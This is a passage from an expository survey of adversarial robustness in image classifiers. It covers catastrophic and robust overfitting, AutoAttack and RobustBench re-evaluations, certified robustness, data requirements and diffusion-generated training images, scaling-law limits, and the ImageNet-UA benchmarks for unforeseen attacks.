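
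Fast training's random start is another remedy, but researchers disagree about why it helps. Wong and colleagues thought it made the training examples more diverse, because plain FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD training to full-budget changes. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so diversity does not explain the benefit. They argue that a random start helps by making the average perturbation smaller, which keeps FGSM where the loss is closer to linear. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well as FGSM with one (45.35% and 45.60%, both with early stopping). The random start only postpones the problem, since robust accuracy without early stopping was zero at a budget of 10/255.

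Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

Here η is a random perturbation within the budget. GradAlign prevented the collapse at budgets as large as 32/255, but it made FGSM training about three times slower, which removes much of the speed advantage of using one step.

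Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images drops, which adds almost no computation. Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none did with them. The method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, slightly above a multi-step method that took about twice the computation. The resets don't work for plain FGSM training, because there the average drifts along with the weights.

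Training with more attack steps reduces the risk of collapse but doesn't eliminate it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that free training and 2-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger perturbation budgets than FGSM training. The dataset matters too, since plain FGSM training did not collapse on ImageNet at budgets of 2/255 or 4/255.

### AutoAttack

Ordinary PGD can overestimate robustness even with many steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to its fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stops moving. A defender can cause this without changing any prediction by multiplying all the class scores by 1,000. One CIFAR-10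 model had 79.67% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack and 40.22% under Croce and Hein's full set of attacks.

Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image with scores z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ ≥ …, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}$$

Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give a loss of −0.5, and so do scores of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000. The loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the input.

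AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if progress has slowed, and goes back to the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR tries to push the image into each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, also with nine target classes.
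4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, up to 5,000 times per image, so masked gradients don't affect it.

AutoAttack measures union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. The table shows seven of the CIFAR-10 models, at budgets of 8/255 or very close to it. The last four rows are defences by other research groups.

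| Model | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Fast training (Wong and colleagues) | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| Robust self-training | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Zhang and Xu's defence | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang's defence | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Xiao and colleagues' defence | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Pang and colleagues' defence | 31.4% | 0.00% |

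On the original figures, Zhang and Xu's defence was the most robust model in the table. Under AutoAttack it was weaker than fast training.

### RobustBench and adaptive attacks

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on each submitted model instead of relying on the developers' own tests. Croce and colleagues exclude models that have zero gradients, make random predictions or run an optimisation loop at test time. These three properties are close to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients, and no standard attack works reliably against models that have them. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found with another attack.

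AutoAttack raises a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient attacks reached, since a black-box attack shouldn't beat white-box ones. Xiao and colleagues' defence triggered this warning. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on it from 30 random starts instead of one, its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

That was a very simple adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Adaptive attacks are often much more elaborate, and people who try to build them can fail. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That may change. *AutoAdvExBench*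 (2025) tests whether language models can write such attacks by themselves, and describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025.

A good AutoAttack score therefore shows only that four particular attacks failed. An attack designed for the defence might still succeed, and developers can tune a defence against a public set of attacks, deliberately or not. An attack can also be stronger than AutoAttack without being tailored to each defence. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used an algorithm to choose a combination of attacks and ran it on 45 of RobustBench's top defences. For 29 of them, the measured accuracy was lower than in any earlier evaluation.

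A more recent case is "ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network at several noisy image resolutions. It had resisted several state-of-the-art attacks, but Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking and used adaptive attacks to cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. An earlier version of their evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget, and the 11% figure comes from the corrected version.

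### Why PGD training has held up

PGD-trained models have lost only a few points of accuracy in these re-evaluations. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model below 47%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 44.04%. One reason is that PGD training produces an ordinary network, without random steps, loops or non-differentiable steps that would obstruct an attacker. The other is that training already uses a multi-step search, so masking that defeats only single-step attacks doesn't lower the training loss.

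AutoAttack's individual results support this. The three gradient attacks left the PGD-trained model with accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28% and 44.75%. Square Attack was weaker, leaving 53.10%, as expected of a black-box attack. On Pang and colleagues' defence, one gradient attack left accuracy at 89.48% and the other two reduced it to 0.00%. Researchers also routinely try new attacks on the PGD-trained model, so its accuracy has held up against far more attacks than that of most models.

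Even multi-step training does not guarantee robustness to stronger attacks. In the AWP experiments, switching from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy about twice as much for MART as for plain PGD training. MART's loss may have improved accuracy against 20-step PGD partly by making that particular attack less effective.

### Attacks and certificates

All of this evidence is empirical, because an attack checks only some points of a perturbation set. A certificate proves that no point in the set changes the prediction. For the two-pixel classifier with the score 20 − 3a − b and a budget of 4 levels, the lowest possible score is 20 − 12 − 4 = 4. This is above zero, so the classifier is right on the whole set and no future attack within it can succeed.

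A simple way to seek a certificate for the score 20 − 3a − b + ab/2 is to add up the worst value of each term, which gives 20 − 12 − 4 − 8 = −4. But the terms can't all take their worst values at once, and the true minimum is again 4, so the classifier is robust even though this method is too crude to prove it. Certified accuracy, the share of images with such a proof, is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

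For small networks, accuracy under attack can be close to true robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues used integer programming to compute the exact robust accuracy of small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A PGD-trained network had 97.66% accuracy under PGD and 96.7% exact robust accuracy. For fast training the figures were 97.53% and 96.8%, so its robustness was not an effect of gradient masking. At a budget of 0.3, the computation was too large to finish. A different MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests, trained to be easy to certify, had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.3 and a certified accuracy of 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between those two figures.

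The gap is usually much wider for large networks, especially those not trained for certification. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. A certificate covers only the stated perturbation set around the images tested, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to a larger budget or a different kind of change.

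## Fresh test images and retraining on other datasets

The gap in robustness between training images and new ones can widen as networks get larger. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at 8/255. It correctly classified 90.3% of attacked training images but only 43.2% of attacked test images. A network a quarter as wide did much worse on attacked training images (50.4%) but slightly better on attacked test images (45.5%).

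### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that training for longer can reduce robust test accuracy, whereas in ordinary training more epochs rarely hurt test accuracy. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network with PGD for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robustness on the training images kept rising. Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so someone watching only clean accuracy would have missed the problem.

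They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table shows robust accuracy under L∞ attacks:

| Dataset | Budget | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a published model, and its final accuracy varied a lot from epoch to epoch. TRADES and one-step training also showed robust overfitting. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack as in training, but only on new images, which distinguishes it from catastrophic overfitting.

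The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them throughout training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. With a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust test accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best version chosen using the test images. The standard remedies for overfitting all did worse when training ran to the end. Blanking out a patch of each image gave 51.2%, blending pairs of images gave 50.9%, and the two penalties on large weights gave 47.0% and 44.8%. Larger networks reached higher peaks but still lost robustness afterwards.

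Early stopping also removes TRADES's apparent lead over plain PGD training. On the same architecture and under the same attack, an early-stopped PGD model had 56.8% robust accuracy and the published TRADES model had 55.0%. Researchers now routinely select a version of a model by its robustness on held-out images, which Pan measured after every epoch in experiments from 2026. Early stopping avoids the decline, but robust accuracy remains far below clean accuracy, which raises the question of whether 50,000 training images are enough.

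### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust classification can need far more examples than ordinary classification. Their proof concerns an artificial problem:

1. Each example has d numbers, x, and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. An unknown vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. One class is centred on θ and the other on −θ.
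3. Each number in x is the class centre's value plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, where σ is a small constant times d^(1/4).
4. The attacker can change each number by at most ε.

For large d, the noise in any single number is much bigger than the signal, but it mostly cancels out when a classifier combines all d numbers. One labelled example is therefore enough for ordinary classification. The learner uses w = yx as the weights and classifies a new input by the sign of its score, w·x.

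Suppose d is 1,000,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 10. The score of a new input from class +1 then averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 100,000, so the classifier almost never errs on clean inputs. As with logistic regression, the worst attack lowers this score by ε‖w‖₁. The weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 8, so ‖w‖₁ is about 8 million. An attacker with ε = 0.25 can therefore lower the score by 2 million, enough to make the classifier mislabel nearly every input. If the learner averages ten examples instead of one, the weights contain less noise, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 660,000. The average score is then still about 340,000, ten times the remaining noise, so the classifier is robust.

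More generally, averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. While noise dominates the weights, the attack lowers the score by roughly εdσ/√n. The classifier is robust only if this is less than d, so it needs about ε²σ² examples, which is proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for a robust error of at most 1% when ε is at most 1/4. When ε is below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough.

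They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If θ is drawn at random and n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is at least about 50%, the same as always giving one answer. The proof uses the learner's posterior mean for θ, which after so few examples is within ε of zero in every entry. The attacker can therefore subtract it from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, leaving the learner unable to tell the classes apart. Ignoring the logarithm, for a fixed ε, multiplying d by 100 multiplies the number of examples needed for robustness by about ten, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

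The Gaussian result depends on the kind of noise. In another artificial problem from the same paper, every number is +1 or −1 and the noise flips some of the signs. Linear classifiers again need about √d times as many examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is enough. The Gaussian result also assumes an L∞ attacker, noise of about the stated size, and a learner who knows nothing about θ beforehand. General knowledge about images, perhaps built into the network's architecture, could reduce the number of examples needed.

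The theorem therefore doesn't establish how many photographs a network needs, but experiments also suggest that robustness takes more data. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to the network greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as expected for images with many intermediate pixel values.

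### Unlabelled and generated images

Additional examples don't always need human labels. In the Gaussian problem, a classifier built from one labelled example can label almost all the others correctly, and training on them can then produce a robust classifier. Robust self-training applies this idea to photographs. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) took its extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was selected from. A classifier picked the 50,000 images that best matched each of the ten classes, which gave 500,000 images to add to the original 50,000. When Rice and colleagues combined this extra data with early stopping, peak robust accuracy for the smaller network rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. The extra data was the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping alone. But few datasets have such a closely matched source of spare images.

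Diffusion models offer an alternative, because they learn to turn random noise into images that resemble their training images and can produce as many as the trainer wants. Researchers usually measure the quality of these images by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model with a lower FID and no outside images. At 8/255 they reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, up from an earlier best of 66.11%, and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, up from 34.64%. The earlier CIFAR-10 record had used 100 million generated images, twice as many as the new one, so better images mattered more here than more images.

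The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A vision transformer is a network that splits an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. They trained the same transformer on CIFAR-10 with different mixtures of real and generated images, then attacked it with 40-step PGD at 8/255:

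| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The 17-point gain in robust accuracy probably overstates the benefit, because Wu and colleagues did not stop training early. The model trained only on real images therefore had no protection against robust overfitting.

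A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 can't add information about the ten classes beyond what the CIFAR-10 images and its own design provide. The success of generated images suggests that the original 50,000 images already contained enough information for about 70% robust accuracy, and that earlier training methods failed to extract it. The low accuracies of 2018 were therefore not a hard limit of the kind in the Gaussian theorem. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used a diffusion model differently, training classifiers to match the model's internal representations of images, which consistently improved robustness.

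### Scaling laws and a limit near 90%

With an unlimited supply of images, the remaining question is how far larger datasets and networks can take robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted several formulas to the results, including this one for the loss on attacked test images:

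$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither changes E. B and E depend on the FID of the images. The fitted formula also predicted the loss for two image generators left out of the fit.

With high-quality images, the most efficient use of compute was to increase the network's size and the number of training images at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million weights. The largest run used 300 million different generated images and produced the 73.71% model at the top of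 RobustBench's ranking.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%, even with a perfect image generator and unlimited compute. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The 73.71% model took a little over 10²¹ operations. The 10³⁰ estimate extrapolates very far from one family of networks on one dataset, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. A different architecture can also do better with less data. Wu and colleagues' largest transformer reached 74.97% with 50 million generated images of slightly lower quality.

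Independent evidence supports a limit below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong and showed them to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a language model that can also classify images. They judged that 727 of the images no longer fitted their original label. Some had become unrecognisable, while others clearly showed an object of a different class. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the model got right, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90.5%.

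A model shouldn't be penalised for images whose correct label has changed. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%. Three raters from the research team are too few to establish the exact numbers, but the study casts doubt on the assumption behind the benchmark's budget, that a change of 8/255 never alters the correct label.

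### The best results on each dataset

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The models with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack were:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
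| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four use MeanSparse, a method from 2024 that modifies a network's internal features after training. The L∞ figure for CIFAR-10 is higher than the 73.71% for RobustBench's top-ranked model. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone, whereas RobustBench also records lower accuracies found with other attacks, which may explain why their rankings differ. The leaderboard may not include the best recent work, since its newest model dates from 2024.

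The leading robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%. Robust models whose exact architecture also has a published ordinary result lost an average of 7.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Does the same recipe work elsewhere?

The main methods work when researchers retrain them on other datasets, but robustness varies widely. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, spread over ten times as many classes. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that the same small network architecture, trained on each dataset with adversarial weight perturbation, reached 50.09% accuracy under L∞ AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 25.16% on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues' generated images raised the record for robust accuracy by more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so using generated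 images carries over well, but a gap of 28 points remained between the two datasets.

ImageNet results are harder to compare because the usual budget is half as large. The leading ImageNet model is 17 points more robust than the leading CIFAR-100 model despite having ten times as many classes to choose from, but the smaller budget may account for much of that difference. The strongest CIFAR models also rely on millions of generated images, while 29 of the 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison used no additional training data.

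A recipe's settings also need to be adjusted for each dataset. Wu and colleagues used a TRADES weight of 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. Pan had to reduce the maximum strength of a training penalty from 4.0 to 1.25 for CIFAR-100. Using published settings unchanged on a new dataset could give a worse result than the method can achieve.

### Changing images without changing their meaning

Datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why networks are easier to make robust on one than on another. Ding and colleagues therefore altered a single property of the images while keeping their content recognisable. They trained a new network on each altered version of the dataset and tested it on images altered in the same way.

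On CIFAR-10 they changed the contrast, using a setting p. At p = 2 the image stays the same. Higher values push each pixel towards 0 or 1, and lower values pull it towards grey. For example, p = 8 changes a pixel of 0.6 to about 0.83. The budget was 8/255 throughout:

| Version of CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
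| p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| p = 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about two points, while robust accuracy more than doubled. At p = 16, the PGD-trained network was almost as accurate under attack as on clean images. Blurring the sharp edges of MNIST digits had the reverse effect. At a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy fell from 98.1% on purely black-and-white digits to 83.1% on the most heavily smoothed ones, although clean accuracy stayed around 99%. Even changing the brightness of CIFAR-10 images made a large difference to robust accuracy, so two collections of the same objects under different lighting could give different results.

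A reversible change to the images can't affect the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier could undo it, but it can affect the best possible robust accuracy by moving images closer together or further apart while the attacker's budget stays the same. Higher contrast increases the distance between classes, and this distance and robust accuracy generally rose together. Distance doesn't fully explain the differences in robustness, however. When Ding and colleagues rescaled black-and-white digits so that the classes were as close together as in a smoothed version, robustness was 98.6% on the rescaled digits and 91.3% on the smoothed ones.

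Ding and colleagues also tested whether high contrast helps because a pixel already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. Letting the attacker push pixels outside the valid range hardly changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so this was not the reason. The rounding argument of Schmidt and colleagues fits the results for nearly black-and-white images, but Ding and colleagues did not find a complete explanation.

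A dataset that is harder to classify can be easier to make robust. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, ordinary training reached 92.7% clean accuracy and PGD training reached 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to outlines, clean accuracy with ordinary training fell to 88.3%, but robust accuracy with PGD training rose to 86.6%.

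## Measured robustness to new perturbations and shifted images

### Changing only the budget

The mildest threat shift keeps the norm and changes the budget. Hou and Liu trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and four with PGD at L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They then tested each network at every budget with 20-step PGD:

| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
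|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Each network is the best at its own budget or within 0.2 points of the best, but training at too small a budget reduces accuracy more than training at too large a one. The network trained at 1/255 is 22.6 points behind the one trained at 8/255 under attacks of 8/255, but only 6.5 points ahead under attacks of 1/255. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a network that resists all the 8/255 perturbations of an image also resists the 1/255 ones. The network trained at 8/255 does worse at 1/255 mainly because it makes more mistakes on clean images. It keeps 95% of its clean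 accuracy under the weaker attack, slightly more than the 93% that the 1/255 network keeps.

A larger network was more specialised to its training budget. A WideResNet trained at 1/255 had 88.55% robust accuracy at that budget and 14.12% at 8/255. It was more robust than the ResNet-18 to attacks of 1/255 and 2/255, but less robust to attacks of 4/255 and 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 fell from 52.95% to 7.23%.

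Hou and Liu found a different pattern for text. They trained news-article classifiers against an attack that swaps words for similar ones, with a threshold on how different the new word may be. The classifier trained at the loosest threshold was the most robust of the fixed-threshold classifiers at four of the five thresholds tested, and lost only about one point of clean accuracy. Training for the strongest expected attack was a good general policy for text, whereas on CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

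Some of that loss may be avoidable. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs and reported 43.10% at 8/255. A similar network in the AWP experiments had a final figure close to this, after falling about eight points from its peak. Robust overfitting therefore probably lowered the results in the last row of the table.

Drawing the training budget at random for each example mostly trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy. Compared with training at 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by 3.9. Hou and Liu instead propose a network that takes the budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features, which adds 4.6% more weights. On CIFAR-10 it beat all five ResNet-18 networks at every budget above zero, and its clean accuracy was 1.2 points below ordinary training.

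Those figures assume that the network is given the correct attack size as an input. When Hou and Liu set this input for clean images and attacked at 8/255, robust accuracy was 11.68%. Setting it to 8/255 throughout is more realistic, and averaged 73.14% over the five budgets, compared with 69.79% for PGD training at 8/255. In their Tiny-ImageNet test with the WideResNet, however, the method did worse than PGD training at 8/255, reaching 21.82% at that budget compared with 39.61%.

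### ImageNet-UA and the mUAR score

An attacker can also choose a perturbation set with a different shape. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced a benchmark for this called ImageNet-UA. They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using eight attacks at a range of sizes, and tested the networks against attacks they had not seen in training. Three of the attacks use the L∞, L2 and L1 norms. The other five use gradients to adjust a different kind of distortion:

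- Elastic warps the image by moving its pixels along a smooth field.
- JPEG alters the frequency values that the JPEG format stores instead of the pixels.
- Fog covers the image with a fog-like pattern.
- Snow adds snowflakes and adjusts their brightness and direction.
- Gabor overlays a striped noise texture.

A fair average over such different attacks is hard to define. An elastic warp of size 4 and an L1 change of size 153,000 have no common unit, and testing at a single size can mislead. One network trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist Elastic at small sizes but failed at large ones. Kang and colleagues therefore tested each attack A at six sizes, ε₁ to ε₆, and divided by the accuracy that a specialist can reach:

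$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the accuracy of the network under test. ATA, or adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy achieved at that size by any network trained against attack A. For Elastic, the six ATA values are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which total 402.3. A hypothetical network that scores 80, 70, 45, 20, 5 and 0 has a total of 220, so its UAR is 100 × 220 / 402.3, or about 55. A network with a UAR of 100 matches the total for networks trained against the attack, but it can still misclassify images.

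The mean score, mUAR, averages UAR over L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. It leaves out L∞ and L2 because most defences train against one of those two. The table shows the main results, with budgets in levels out of 255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, L∞ | UAR, L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, ε = 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
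| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Training against small L∞ attacks greatly improves robustness to the six unforeseen attacks. The benefit peaks at a training budget of about 4 to 8 levels, and at 32 levels the mUAR is roughly the same as at 1. Someone who tested only with L∞ attacks would have missed this decline and picked the network trained at 16 levels as the best of the L∞ group.

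Kang and colleagues attribute this to training at large budgets, which they say fits the network closely to L∞ changes and makes it less robust to other distortions. UAR in the L2 column falls from 73.6 to 41.9 over the same range, which supports their explanation. Lower clean accuracy can't be the main cause, because the network trained on the largest L2 attacks has even lower clean accuracy than the one trained at 32 levels but still has an mUAR of 50.5. Kang and colleagues' explanation is still an inference from the scores, and they did not examine what the networks had learned.

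L2 training improved robustness substantially against every unforeseen attack except Fog, but its score of 50.7 is far below those of models trained against the same attack they are tested on, which all score above 80. Training against L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation and scored only 50.9. Changing the random seed or cutting the test attacks from 200 steps to 50 made little difference to the results that Kang and colleagues rechecked.

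Some methods raised the mUAR without training on adversarial examples. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, raised it from 13.2 to 23.2 for a ResNet-50 and slightly increased clean accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion additional images raised the mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0. Both scores are well below what L2 training achieved.

### The 2023 revision of ImageNet-UA

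Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the benchmark in 2023 under the same title. The revision has nineteen attacks outside the usual norms, eighteen of them new, and uses eight as its core test. It keeps versions of Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor. Among the other attacks, Wood overlays rings like those in timber, Glitch cuts the image into horizontal bars and shifts their colours, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and Pixel replaces blocks of the image with their average colour. Each attack uses PGD to optimise the distortion's settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake.

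The new score, UA2, is the plain average of a network's accuracy under the eight core attacks, each at a medium size. Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human viewers that images altered this much kept their meaning. UA2 doesn't divide by the accuracy of specialists, and it covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a UA2 of 14% can't be compared directly with an mUAR of 50.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack, 4/255 | UA2 |
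|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | L2, budget 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | No adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

DINOv2 is a large vision transformer trained on many unlabelled images. It had the highest UA2 in the study, about twice that of the better adversarially trained ResNet-50, but little resistance to L∞ attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that a network can do well against unforeseen attacks without being robust in the usual norms.

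That conclusion is sound, but the comparison doesn't show that large-scale pretraining works better than adversarial training. DINOv2 differs from the ResNet-50s in architecture, amount of training data and size, with more than ten times as many weights. The ViT-base is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is only 1.9 points even though it is much smaller than DINOv2. The effect of adversarial training is clearest when the architecture stays the same. It raised the UA2 of a ResNet-50 from 1.6% to 10.0% or 13.9%. An ordinarily trained ConvNeXt of the same size as the one in the table had a UA2 of 9.7%. Adversarial training more than doubled that figure but lowered clean accuracy by 7.7 points.

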